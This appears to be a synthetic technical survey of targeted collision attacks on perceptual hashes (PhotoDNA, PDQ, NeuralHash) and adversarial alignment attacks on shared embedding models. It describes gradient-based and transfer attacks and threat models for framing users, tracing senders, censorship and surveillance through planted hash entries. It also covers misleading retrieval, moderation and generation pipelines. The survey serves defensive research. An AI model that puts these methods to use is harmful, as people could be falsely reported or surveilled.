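# Targeted collisions in perceptual hashing and adversarial alignment in shared embedding spaces: which defences carry over

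## What perceptual hashes and shared embeddings compute, and what counts as a targeted collision

A perceptual hash is a function that turns an image, video or sound into a short fingerprint, called a digest, and gives files that look or sound alike the same digest or nearby ones. Online services use perceptual hashes to recognise copies of already identified material by comparing the digest of each upload with a stored list. Copyright holders and organisations that search for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) rely on this. The most common functions in the research are Microsoft's PhotoDNA, Facebook's PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash.

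A shared embedding space works similarly, but matches inputs more loosely. Neural networks place images, sounds and text as points in one space, so that a photo of a dog, a recording of barking and the word "dog" are close together. Search engines, classifiers and image generators then use only these points.

Both kinds of system match inputs by how close their digests or embeddings are, which exposes both to a similar attack. An attacker can alter an innocent picture, often barely visibly, until its digest matches that of a quite different picture. Researchers have published such targeted collisions against all three hashes. They have since shown the counterpart for shared spaces, adversarial alignment, in which an altered picture or sound is embedded close to an unrelated target. How much the two computations have in common determines whether the embedding attacks were predictable from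 the hashing attacks, and which hashing defences still help against embedding attacks.

### Why a perceptual hash cannot resist collisions in the ordinary sense

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, distinguishes cryptographic hashing, which finds exact matches, from perceptual hashing, which finds very similar images (*Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology*, 2022). Changing a single pixel scrambles the whole output of a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this "avalanche effect" with perceptual hashing, where similar images should get similar digests.

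Cryptographers want a hash function $H$ to be collision resistant. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (2025) defines this as requiring that every efficient algorithm have only a negligible chance of producing any two inputs $x_1 \neq x_2$ with $H(x_1) = H(x_2)$.

A perceptual hash is designed to fail this test. Saving a photo again at slightly lower quality produces a different file, and the hash is useless unless the two files' hashes match. Perceptual hashes belong to the general family of locality-sensitive hashes, whose definition requires similar inputs to collide. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) states that any two inputs within a distance $r$ of each other must collide with probability at least $p_1$, where the probability is over the random choice of the hash function.

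So the requirement has to be weaker. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, propose "illegitimate collision resistance", which means that nobody should be able to find two *perceptually different* inputs whose digests are equal or within the matching threshold. The difficulty is defining "perceptually different". They judge similarity directly, by colour, structure, content and noise, because each mathematical measure they know of misses some of these.

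Robust hashing is more promising when there is a formula for distance. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) describes recent work by Bogdanov and colleagues on compressing hashes for ordinary Euclidean distance. Under a new computational assumption, it is infeasible to find two inputs whose true distance differs much from the distance estimated from their digests. Tolerance to small changes therefore rules out ordinary collision resistance but not every robust substitute for it. However, Euclidean distance between pixels is a poor measure of visual similarity, because a slight crop changes almost every pixel value but leaves the picture looking the same.

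The lack of an avalanche effect also helps an attacker search for a collision. With SHA-256, an input whose digest differs from the target in ten bits is no better a starting point than one that differs in a hundred. With a perceptual hash, small changes to the picture tend to make small changes to the digest, so the attacker can use the remaining distance to guide the search. *Squint Hard Enough*, by Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, traces the weakness of these functions to their most useful feature, their robustness to small modifications. Educated Guesswork's *Perceptual versus cryptographic hashes for CSAM scanning* explains that exact matching is easy to evade and hard to forge, while perceptual matching is harder to evade and easier to forge. However, perceptual matching is hard to evade only for people who don't know the algorithm, and easy to forge only for people who do.

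### PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash in outline

Microsoft Research and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009. Its owners have never published the exact design, and companies that license it sign non-disclosure agreements, so public descriptions rely on partial disclosures and reverse engineering. In the version that Prokos and colleagues summarise, the function shrinks the picture to a small greyscale square and divides it into a six-by-six grid of cells. The cells overlap so that slight cropping doesn't change the result much. An edge filter then measures how sharply the brightness changes within each cell, and the function sums the leftward, rightward, upward and downward changes separately. The four sums from each of the 36 cells make 144 numbers. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel give the hash length as 1,152 bits, or eight bits per number.

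For years researchers could study PhotoDNA only by running a leaked copy as a black box. Prokos and colleagues took it to be non-differentiable, so an attacker could not directly compute its gradient, the direction in which to change each pixel to alter the output fastest. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gives the first mathematical description of a function, "Alleged PhotoDNA", whose outputs are identical to PhotoDNA's on a large database of test images. Contrary to the earlier assumption, this function is differentiable, and it is piecewise linear. It also ignores hue, because it uses only the sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values.

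Facebook published the whole design of PDQ in 2019. The function reduces the picture to a 64-by-64 map of brightness and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the map as a sum of light-and-dark wave patterns from coarse to fine. It keeps the strengths of a 16-by-16 block of the coarse patterns and compares each of these 256 values with their median. Values above the median become 1 and the rest become 0, which gives a 256-bit digest.

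NeuralHash replaces the hand-made steps with a learned one. Apple announced it in August 2021 as part of a plan to check photos on users' devices before upload to iCloud. The company withdrew the plan after heavy criticism, but the function is still on its devices. Struppek and colleagues, who extracted it from a Mac, describe two stages. First, a neural network with 1.8 million parameters turns the picture into 128 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 128-dimensional space. Then 96 fixed planes divide that space, and each sets one bit according to which side of it the point is on. Pictures whose points are on the same side of every plane get the same 96-bit digest.

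To compare two digests, a system needs a distance $d$ and a matching threshold $\Delta$. Files $A$ and $B$ match if

$$d\big(H(A), H(B)\big) \le \Delta .$$

The usual distance between strings of bits is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which they differ. PDQ's documentation, as quoted on pkg.go.dev, recommends treating two digests as a match if they differ in 31 or fewer of their 256 bits. Two unrelated digests would differ in about 128 if their bits were independent. For PhotoDNA's 144 numbers, researchers use either the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences) or the L2 distance (the straight-line distance). Microsoft has disclosed neither its distance nor its threshold, so every published PhotoDNA result depends on a threshold that the researchers chose.

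It is unclear whether NeuralHash requires an exact match. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) promised that a cropped, resized or black-and-white copy "has the same hash", and a post on Educated Guesswork likewise interprets the scanning system as requiring exact equality, $\Delta = 0$. The same post quotes a warning that hardware rounding makes different Apple devices compute digests that differ by a few bits. An equality rule would need some way to handle those differences. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel instead read Apple's documents as also accepting near-matches.

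### Encoders, contrastive training and shared spaces

A diagram in Facebook's PDQ documentation, reproduced in Hypha's *Similarity at scale*, places image-matching methods on a spectrum from exact bit comparison, through the "syntactic" methods PhotoDNA and PDQ, to "semantic" machine-learning methods. NeuralHash combines elements of the syntactic and semantic methods. Its first stage is an encoder, a network that turns an input into a vector, in this case an embedding of 128 numbers. Its second stage turns that embedding into a hash.

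Encoders of this sort learn by contrastive training. The training data come in pairs that belong together, and the network adjusts itself so that the two members of a pair land close to each other and far from everything else. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

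The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If every vector has length 1, as in Google's EmbeddingGemma 2, the cosine is the dot product $u^\top v$.

Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, print the training loss for Google's commercial embedding model. Leaving out its extra terms for especially confusable examples and for duplicates, the loss for a query $q_i$ with its true partner $p_i$, in a batch with other items $p_j$, is

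$$-\log \frac{e^{\cos(q_i,p_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(q_i,p_j)/\tau}} .$$

The fraction is the true partner's share of the total score, and training pushes it towards 1. The constant $\tau$, the temperature, sets how much a small lead counts. If the true partner has a cosine of 0.3, its only rival has 0.1, and $\tau$ is 0.05, the true partner's share is 98 per cent. The loss therefore rewards beating the rivals and puts little pressure on a true pair to reach a cosine near 1.

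Models map different media into one space in several ways. Older models such as CLIP use separate encoders for images and text, trained on pictures paired with their captions. Gemini Embedding 2 converts text, images, video and audio into one kind of token sequence and passes them all through a single network, which returns up to 3,072 numbers. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model that feeds the outputs of an image encoder and an audio encoder into a common network, which returns 768 numbers.

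Not every combination needs its own training pairs. *Fusion Embedding* (2026) reports adding sound to a finished model of text, images and video by aligning audio with text alone. Searching for images by sound then worked as well, with no paired sound and pictures in the training data, because both already had their place relative to text. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, call this emergent alignment. Their wider term, organic alignment, covers it together with the alignment that comes from explicit pairs. They measure it on a set $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs that really belong together as the mean cosine

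$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \cos\big(E(x),E(y)\big),$$

where $E$ stands for whichever encoder suits the input. Organic alignment turns out to be fairly weak, which fits a loss that asks only for a lead over rivals.

Perceptual hashes and shared embedding spaces define similarity differently. NeuralHash's training pairs consisted of a picture and a transformed version of it, such as a scaled or cropped copy. A shared space is trained on items that have the same meaning. Photographs of two different dogs should therefore not match under a perceptual hash, but should lie close together in a shared space. A hash match is usually either right or wrong, while a match in a shared space can be right to a greater or lesser degree.

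### The attacks, defined

The vocabulary comes from cryptography, with adjustments. Below, "matches" means that the digest distance is at most $\Delta$.

| Term | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preimage | a digest $D$ | any input whose digest is $D$ or matches it |
| Second preimage | an input $x_1$ | a different input $x_2$ that matches $x_1$ |
| Targeted collision | a chosen image and the digest of an unrelated one | an altered version that still looks like the chosen image and matches the unrelated one |
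| Natural collision | two different-looking images that nobody altered to make them match | they match anyway |
| Evasion | a known image with a stored digest | an altered version that still looks like the known image and no longer matches |
| Adversarial alignment | a chosen input and an unrelated target, perhaps in another medium | an altered input that still seems unchanged to people and whose embedding lies close to the target's |

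Second preimages would break a cryptographic hash but are routine for a perceptual hash, since a resized copy of an image is one. A preimage may also be useless to an attacker if it looks like static, because nobody would share it or take it for an ordinary photo. The dangerous case is the targeted collision, an image that looks like one thing but whose hash matches that of a different image. Prokos and colleagues point out that an attacker can make one using only the target image's digest, without seeing the image itself.

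Natural collisions occur without an attacker. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found some in both NeuralHash and PhotoDNA among ordinary photos of faces, and they matter for any estimate of how often a system errs when nobody is attacking it. Terminology varies, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel call natural collisions simply "collisions" and all others "non-natural". Evasion is the opposite failure to a targeted collision, and Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* lists the two together, as induced false negatives and induced false positives respectively.

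Now the two attack goals can stand side by side. Let $x'$ be the attacker's altered input, which people still take for the original $x$, and let $t$ be the target. On the left is a targeted collision, on the right adversarial alignment against a system that picks the nearest candidate:

$$d\big(H(x'),H(t)\big)\le \Delta \qquad\qquad \cos\big(E(x'),E(t)\big) > \max_{r \neq t}\,\cos\big(E(x'),E(r)\big)$$

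The condition for the hash is absolute. The altered image must come within $\Delta$ of the target, and no other entry in the database affects the result. The condition for the embedding is relative, because the altered image must lie closer to the target than to any other candidate $r$. Zero-shot classification works this way (the system gives an input the label whose embedding lies closest, with no training for that set of labels), and retrieval works in much the same way. The same altered image can therefore succeed against one list of labels and fail against another. Some embedding systems apply a fixed cut-off, $\cos(E(x'),E(t)) \ge s$, and then the two conditions have the same form. Schechter Vera and colleagues added terms to their training loss to make absolute scores more reliable for such uses.

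Suppose a perceptual hash produces eight-bit digests, and the system reports a match when two digests differ in at most two bits. The stored picture has the digest 10110010. A recompressed copy has the digest 10110110, which differs in one bit, so it rightly matches. An unrelated photo of a garden has the digest 01101011, which differs in five bits, so it does not match. An attacker who alters the garden photo so that its digest becomes 10111011 has changed three of those five bits, and the system reports a match because only two still differ. If the system required identical digests, the attacker would have to change all five. Unaltered pictures can also match by accident. Of the 256 possible digests, 37 lie within two bits of the stored one, so if all digests were equally common, about one unrelated image in seven would match. Real digests are far longer, which makes such accidents much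 rarer.

A simple embedding space could have two dimensions and two labels, "dog" at $(1, 0)$ and "fire alarm" at $(0, 1)$. A photo of a dog has the embedding $(0.8, 0.6)$. Its cosine is 0.8 with "dog" and 0.6 with "fire alarm", so the system labels it "dog". An alteration that turns the vector by 16 degrees, to $(0.6, 0.8)$, swaps the two cosines, and the label becomes "fire alarm". If a label also required a cosine of at least 0.9, that alteration would fail, and the attacker would have to turn the vector further, for example to $(0.28, 0.96)$. The altered photo would then be closer to "fire alarm", at 0.96, than the original photo was to "dog", at 0.8. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in practice, where they could make adversarial alignment closer than any organic alignment.

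### What the attacker can see

How hard these attacks are depends on the attacker's access to the function. With white-box access, the attacker has the full function or model and can compute its gradients. With query access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. An attacker who cannot reach the target, or can make only a few queries, may alter an input to fool a surrogate, a different model that the attacker does have, and hope that it also fools the target. Zhang and colleagues call this a transfer attack and note that its success depends on how alike the two models are. They also study a hybrid, in which the attacker prepares an input on surrogates and then refines it with queries to the target.

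PDQ is public, so anyone has white-box access to it. NeuralHash became white-box once people had extracted it from Apple's devices. The leaked PhotoDNA program gave researchers query access, and because they could run it on their own computers, they had no query limit and left no log for Microsoft to read. The description of PhotoDNA by Deryck and colleagues has since made white-box methods possible.

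Google's announcement, *Gemini Embedding 2* (Choi and Duerig, 2026), offers the model through an API, which gives customers query access. EmbeddingGemma 2 is free to download, so anyone can have white-box access to it. Schechter Vera and colleagues trained EmbeddingGemma 2 partly with a loss that pulls each of its vectors towards the corresponding vector from the larger Gemini Embedding 2. That makes the open model a natural candidate for a surrogate in attacks on the closed one, although similar outputs do not guarantee that attacks transfer.

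The attacker's knowledge of the defence also matters. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get around it. In the white-box tests of *Double Down on Defense* (2026), a study of protections for eight perceptual hashes, the attacker knows the hash, the matching rule, the threshold and the defence itself.

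## What a false match can cause, and what the attacker has to know

The harm from a false match depends mostly on the system around the matching function. A reviewer needs to find out who can choose the target, what the system does when it finds a match, and who sees the result. The same altered picture might get someone's account closed on one service and only move a photo up the search results on another.

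### Harms from a false hash match

When a service scans uploads for illegal images, a match can lead to human review, closure of the account and a report to the authorities. Prokos and colleagues note that providers often ban the people they report even when the police decide the match was false. An attacker who only wants to hurt someone may therefore succeed even if the match is later found to be false.

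Their taxonomy of harms is about encrypted services that scan for known images, but much of it applies to any hash-matching system. An attacker can use a targeted collision to make an innocent picture match a digest already in the database, and then circulate the picture. The attacker can also alter an illegal picture to match an innocent one, and then get the altered picture added to the database.

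The simplest harm is a false report against a user. The attacker needs a known digest from the database to make an ordinary-looking picture whose hash matches it. The victim receives the picture and uploads it, and the system flags it. The attacker doesn't need to see the result.

Tracing who shares an image takes more access. Prokos and colleagues describe an anonymous messaging system where the attacker can post pictures but can't tell who receives them. The attacker takes a picture that a certain group of people will probably forward, alters it to match a digest in the database, and posts it. Each person who forwards it triggers a match, and the match notices reveal who sent it and when. So the attacker also has to see those notices, as the operator, as an insider, by breaking in, or through an organisation that receives the reports. Insider access is a realistic threat, since US prosecutors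 charged Twitter employees in 2019 with spying on critics of the Saudi government. But an insider with that much access to an unencrypted service could probably read the messages anyway, so tracing by collision matters most where encryption would otherwise prevent that.

An attacker doesn't need to know what the database already contains to add an illegal picture altered to have the same digest as an innocent one. The attacker needs the innocent picture's digest, which anyone with the picture and the hash function can compute, and a way to get an entry accepted. Database curators rely on outside submissions, and the altered picture still looks illegal, so a reviewer has no visible reason to reject it. Once it is in the database, the system flags anyone who sends the innocent picture.

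An attacker could use such an entry to censor a lawful image, such as a political campaign picture. The attacker could also frame someone, given knowledge of a picture that person is going to send. Prokos and colleagues suggest arranging this by sending the victim a meme they are likely to share. The attacker doesn't need to see the match notices to do either of these things. An attacker who does see them can also learn each time someone sends the picture. Keeping the database secret makes it harder to circulate a disguised picture, but it doesn't prevent any of these attacks, because the attacker supplies the entry.

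Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2022) extended the idea from a single picture to a physical place in *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*. Their attacker wants to watch a place, such as a room in an art gallery, through visitors' photos. The attacker photographs the room in advance, picks a limited set of digests that should match many visitors' photos, and gets illegal-looking pictures with those digests into the database. The scanning system then flags matching photos of the room and decrypts them for the attacker, who might be a state, a police agency or an insider at the provider.

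They tested this on PDQ and NeuralHash, with ordinary pictures standing in for illegal ones and with photos of real places from Instagram and their own cameras. When planted entries made up 5 per cent of the database, the surveillance rate (roughly, the share of photos of the place that the system flagged) was over 40 per cent. In a database of a million digests, however, 5 per cent would mean about 50,000 planted entries, and only an attacker with great influence over the curators could manage that. Apple's 2021 plan also required several organisations to vet the entries. Better detection of illegal images made the surveillance more effective, which is more worrying for a system's designer. A system that still recognises an illegal image after larger changes will also match more of the different views that visitors photograph.

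Besides finding illegal content, fingerprint matching can help to tell AI-generated media from camera originals, and there a false match produces a false label. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn of "reversal" attacks, which make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. An attacker could discredit a real photo by making its fingerprint collide with that of an AI-generated picture. Young and colleagues consider fingerprinting unsuitable for high-confidence validation and recommend it only for manual forensic work.

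### Scanning on a server and on the user's device

With server-side scanning, the operator can keep both the hash function and the database on its own machines. It also already holds the user's files, so an employee who checks a flagged picture sees nothing the company couldn't see before.

Device-side scanning is meant for services where encryption keeps the operator from seeing the files. Prokos and colleagues describe three designs:

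- The phone stores the database of digests and does the comparison itself. Users can then extract the digests.
- The phone computes digests, in full or in part, and sends them to the provider for comparison. The provider then holds a digest of every picture, which may reveal something about what it depicts.
- A cryptographic protocol compares the phone's digests with the provider's database while keeping each side's data from the other. Apple planned a version of this.

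In all three, at least part of the hash function runs on hardware the user controls. People can extract it, as they did with NeuralHash, and then attack it with white-box methods. The cryptographic protocol protects the database but doesn't hide the function.

A false match also does more damage on an encrypted service, because the match is what gives the provider access to the picture. Under Apple's plan, the provider would have received low-resolution copies of the matching pictures for review once an account had enough matches. Even a reviewer who correctly dismissed the matches would have seen someone's private photos. Prokos and colleagues make a similar point against the view that human review makes collisions harmless. Requiring several matches means one collision is not enough, but an attacker who can make one can usually make more.

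A device-side system could instead block matching pictures without reporting them. An attacker could still use it to censor a lawful image, but would get no match notices to help trace anyone.

### Where device-side scanning stands in late 2026

The best-known attempt to scan private photos on users' devices for known illegal images is still Apple's plan, which the company abandoned in December 2022. According to a comment quoted by Tsai (2025) in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*, Apple's current Communication Safety feature seems intended to keep children from sending and receiving nudity, whereas the EU proposals aim to catch adults who share abuse material. Prokos and colleagues knew of no service that compared media with a database stored on the device, although some Xiaomi phones had used that design for keywords.

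In the EU, companies may voluntarily scan unencrypted messages. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo do so, according to Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026). The earlier temporary rules lapsed on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament had rejected an extension (eucrim, *CSAM Regulation*). In July the EU adopted a replacement that runs until 3 April 2028, the *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026).

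The new regulation does not cover communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" appear to cover a picture that an app scans on the phone just before encrypting it, so a provider of an encrypted messenger can't rely on the regulation to justify device-side scanning. Parliament added the exclusion at second reading on 9 July. France accepted the text so that scanning could resume, but objected in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) that the wording was "very broad".

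The regulation also has a gap that matters for targeted collisions. A provider must have a person confirm suspected grooming, and suspected abuse material that nobody has identified before, before reporting it. This requirement does not apply to matches with already identified material, although the regulation does require general human oversight and, where necessary, human intervention. Because the system classifies a targeted collision as a match with identified material, the provider could report it before anyone has looked at the picture. Providers must, however, keep errors as low as possible, correct them without delay and publish their error rates.

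The permanent rules are still under negotiation. The European Commission's 2022 proposal included scanning encrypted content, but by June 2026 the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave it out, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that a sixth round of talks in late September ended without agreement on scanning private chats. On 2 December, Reuter reported on a leaked proposal from the Irish Council presidency to remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that removing it could permit device-side scanning. The next round of talks is due on 8 December.

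UK law has no equivalent exclusion. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom require a service to use accredited technology to find CSAM, including in private messages, and does not exempt encrypted services. While the bill was before Parliament, the government said that Ofcom could use the power only where technically feasible.

### Uses that read a shared embedding

A false hash match usually has one consequence, which the operator has chosen in advance. An embedding can have many uses. Once the encoder $E$ has produced it, any number of separate programs can work from it without looking at the input again. Zhang and colleagues describe several uses that an altered image or sound can mislead:

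- **Search and retrieval.** An altered photo can come up in searches that have nothing to do with what people see in it. Recommender systems are open to the same manipulation, as are chatbots that look up documents before answering.
- **Zero-shot labelling.** The altered input gets the attacker's label. The labels may come from another medium, so that a sound, for example, gets a category defined by pictures.
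- **Moderation.** An attacker can make harmless content look dangerous to a detection tool. The opposite is also possible, with harmful content passing as harmless.
- **Text generation.** A language model that receives the embedding describes the attacker's target instead of the picture.
- **Image generation.** A diffusion model, which produces pictures from an embedding, draws the target.

One altered input can mislead several of these uses because they all receive the same vector. Let $\phi$ be any program that works from the embedding, $x'$ the altered input and $t$ the target. If a small change in the vector changes the program's output by at most $L$ times as much, then

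$$\lVert \phi(E(x'))-\phi(E(t))\rVert \le L\,\lVert E(x')-E(t)\rVert .$$

The closer the two embeddings are, the more the program treats the altered input like the target. For vectors of length 1, the distance on the right is $\sqrt{2-2\cos(E(x'),E(t))}$. A photo and its true caption with a cosine of 0.3 are about 1.18 apart, while an altered photo with a cosine of 0.98 to its target is 0.2 away. A program that must accept pairs as far apart as the first is unlikely to reject the second.

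The attacker doesn't need to know which programs will use the vector, and some of them may not exist yet. Zhang and colleagues altered an image of a Magritte painting of an apple so that its embedding lay close to the sentence "Everything we see hides another thing." Text and image generators then responded to the painting as if it meant that sentence. The target can also be a type of input the application doesn't accept. Zhang and colleagues describe an accessibility tool that accepts only pictures and describes them aloud. An attacker could align a picture with any chosen text, and the tool would read out a description based on that text.

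Still, a close embedding does not guarantee that an attack succeeds in every use. The bound is weak if $L$ is large, and a tiny change in the vector can flip a label. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that an attack on a generator succeeds only if the generated output shows the target. A reviewer should test each important use separately.

The attacker also needs different things than in hashing. The target can be an ordinary word or sentence, so there is often no secret digest to discover. Even if a moderation tool uses a private set of banned examples, the attacker may be able to aim at their general meaning. The attacker does need some access to the encoder or a good surrogate. For labelling, it also helps to know the rival labels.

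Getting an item into the collection is often easier too. An attacker must deceive a curator to plant an entry in a hash database, but many search and recommendation systems index whatever their users upload. The results are often public, so the attacker can check whether the attack worked.

The table assumes that the attacker can also run the hash function or encoder, query it, or use a surrogate.

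| System | Target | Further knowledge or access needed | Consequence of a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash scanning, disguised picture in circulation | A digest in the database | That digest | False report or account ban |
| Hash scanning on an encrypted service, tracing | A digest in the database | That digest and sight of match notices | The attacker learns who forwarded the picture |
| Hash scanning, disguised picture in the database | An innocent picture | Its digest and a way into the database | Framing or censorship; monitoring too, if the attacker sees match notices |
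| Device-side hash scanning, physical surveillance | Photos of a place | Photos taken there in advance, a way into the database and sight of flagged pictures | The attacker sees private photos of the place |
| Fingerprint registry for AI-generated media | A registered fingerprint | That fingerprint | A real photo looks synthetic |
| Embedding search or recommendation | A likely query or topic | A way to add an item to the collection | An unrelated item ranks highly |
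| Embedding labelling or moderation | A label | Preferably the rival labels | Wrong label or false alarm |
| Text or image generation from an embedding | Any text, image or sound that the encoder accepts | A way to get the input to the generator | The output describes or shows the target |

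## Published targeted collisions against NeuralHash, PDQ and PhotoDNA

Researchers attacked NeuralHash with white-box access, but at first treated PDQ and PhotoDNA as black boxes. The difference in access greatly affected how quickly they could force a match and how close the match was. The papers also define a match differently, so their success rates are rarely comparable.

### Exact collisions before NeuralHash

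Perceptual hashes have been in use since the early 2000s, but machine-learning attacks on them are much more recent. The first ones focused on deep hashes, which compute a digest from a neural network's embedding. Some were evasion attacks. Others targeted a whole category, such as dogs, by altering a picture so that its digest resembled those of pictures in that category. That is enough to spoil image search results, but not to fool a duplicate detector, which looks for one particular picture.

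In *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (2020), Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer, both then at Facebook AI, attempted the harder task of matching an unrelated picture's hash bit for bit. Their paper appears to be the first to report exact targeted collisions. They were concerned about an attacker planting an entry in the hash database.

They had white-box access to nine hashes. Three were "shallow" hashes, which use fixed image operations with no learned parts. aHash compares each pixel of a shrunken picture with the average brightness, dHash records whether the brightness rises or falls from one pixel to the next, and pHash, like PDQ, compares the strengths of coarse wave patterns with their median. The other six were deep hashes built on the image classifiers AlexNet, ResNet and EfficientNet. In each configuration they tried 1,000 pairs of pictures from different categories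 and 1,000 from the same category. They counted only identical digests as successes, because an exact collision works at any matching threshold.

| Hash (256 bits) | Exact targeted collisions | Exact matches by accident |
|---|---|---|
| aHash | 100% | 0.2% |
| dHash | 97.0% | under 0.1% |
| pHash | 97.3% | under 0.1% |
| AlexNet | 94.1% | under 0.1% |
| ResNet (three sizes) | 100% | under 0.1% |
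| EfficientNet-B3 | 95.7% | under 0.1% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 100% | under 0.1% |

These rates are high partly because a binary digest throws so much away. Each bit usually records whether some measured quantity lies above or below a cut-off. Let $f_j(x)$ be the quantity behind bit $j$ minus its cut-off, so that the bit is 1 when $f_j(x) \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. The altered picture $x'$ then has the same digest as the target $t$ if, for every bit $j$,

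$$f_j(x') \ge 0 \iff f_j(t) \ge 0 .$$

The quantities can be quite different in the two pictures, because the attacker only has to push each one with the wrong sign just past zero and keep the signs of the others unchanged.

A tiny change to a picture almost never makes a bit jump from 0 to 1, so the gradient of the finished digest is zero nearly everywhere and can't guide changes to the picture. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer replaced the jump with a smooth curve in their calculations. Shallow hashes, which contain no neural network, were then about as easy to collide as deep ones.

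The experiments also covered attackers who know only part of the function. A hash is a chain of steps, and if two pictures give the same result at any step, they give the same result at every later one. An attacker can therefore aim for a collision partway along the chain without knowing the later steps. The three shallow hashes all begin by shrinking the picture in a similar way, so an attacker who knew only the shrinking method could make two pictures match at that step without knowing which hash was in use. Among the deep hashes, the attack carried over well between hashes that shared a base network, even if they used different methods to turn the embedding into bits. Here Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer counted near-matches as successes, using thresholds at which 99 per cent of matches were correct.

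Attacks aimed at the first layers of a deep network tended to turn the altered picture visibly into the target, which defeats the purpose of making two different-looking pictures share a hash. Attacks aimed at later layers kept the original picture recognisable but transferred less well to other hashes. Attacks made for a shallow hash rarely worked on a deep one, or vice versa.

The abstract calls the alterations in the successful pictures "minuscule", but the measurements are less clear. The deep hashes needed much smaller changes than the shallow ones by average pixel difference. They did worse than aHash on structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical pictures, with 0.61 to 0.66 against 0.76. A reviewer who reads that an attack is "imperceptible" should look at the pictures as well as the scores.

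### NeuralHash, with the whole network in hand

People extracted NeuralHash in August 2021 and produced targeted collisions within hours. Struppek and colleagues, with white-box access, then forced false matches for 90.81 per cent of 10,000 pictures.

Without any such method, an attacker would have to try pictures at random, a search that gradients make unnecessary. If NeuralHash behaved like an ideal 96-bit hash, matching a given digest would take around $2^{96}$ attempts, or about 80 thousand trillion trillion. Even finding any two pictures that match would take about $2^{48}$, or 280 trillion.

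NeuralHash supplies these gradients readily. Let $E(x)$ be the 128-number embedding from its first stage, and let $w_j$ be the direction at right angles to the $j$-th of its 96 planes. The quantity behind bit $j$ is then $f_j(x) = w_j^\top E(x)$, and its gradient with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla f_j(x) = J(x)^\top w_j ,$$

where $J(x)$ is a table of how strongly each of the 128 numbers responds to each pixel. Standard machine-learning software computes this sort of product routinely, because networks learn by following gradients too. Training holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the network. The attack holds the network fixed and adjusts the picture. Prokos and colleagues therefore found it unsurprising that NeuralHash fell to common techniques.

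Using the gradient also lets an attacker keep the changes so faint. A colour picture of 360 by 360 pixels consists of 388,800 numbers. Suppose that some bit depended equally on all of them, and that an attacker changed each by a single brightness step, which few people would notice. If the steps went up or down at random, they would mostly cancel out, and their total effect would typically be about 624 steps, the square root of 388,800. If every step followed the gradient, none would cancel, and the total would be 388,800 steps, about 624 times as much. The real attack is harder because it has to get all 96 bits right together and the network is not a simple sum, but the attacker has thousands of adjustable numbers for every bit.

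*Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) examined whether the same attacks could work without the network's weights, and found that NeuralHash is approximately linear in its inputs. If it were exactly linear, the change that most quickly raises the value behind a given hash bit would be the same for every picture, so an attacker could learn it from examples. Many researchers regard gradient attacks as unavoidable for any deep network, so the 2021 collisions alone are weak evidence against NeuralHash in particular, but an attack that works without the weights suggests a deeper flaw in its design.

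### PDQ and PhotoDNA as black boxes

Neither PDQ nor PhotoDNA contains a neural network, and Prokos and colleagues expected both to be harder targets. They ran Facebook's published PDQ code and the leaked PhotoDNA program as black boxes. Their method estimates a gradient by making small random changes to the picture, measuring how each one affects the distance to the target digest, and averaging the results into a direction that should reduce that distance.

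An attacker using this method needs to see the full digest of every trial picture to detect slight progress. A scanning service that returns only "match" or "no match" reveals much less.

To decide what would count as a match, they compared 157 different-looking photos with one another, for a total of 24,492 comparisons. The smallest distance was 92 bits under PDQ and 1,809 under PhotoDNA, so they set the thresholds just below, at 90 and 1,800. They then ran the attack on 30 randomly chosen pairs of pictures from ImageNet, a standard research collection.

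| | PDQ | PhotoDNA |
|---|---|---|
| Matching threshold | 90 bits | 1,800 (L1 distance) |
| Successes according to the text | 30 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Successes according to the tables | 100% | 83–90%, depending on the variant |
| Time per attack | about 3 hours | about 4 hours |
| Average size of the alteration, by variant | 78–125 | 38–59 |

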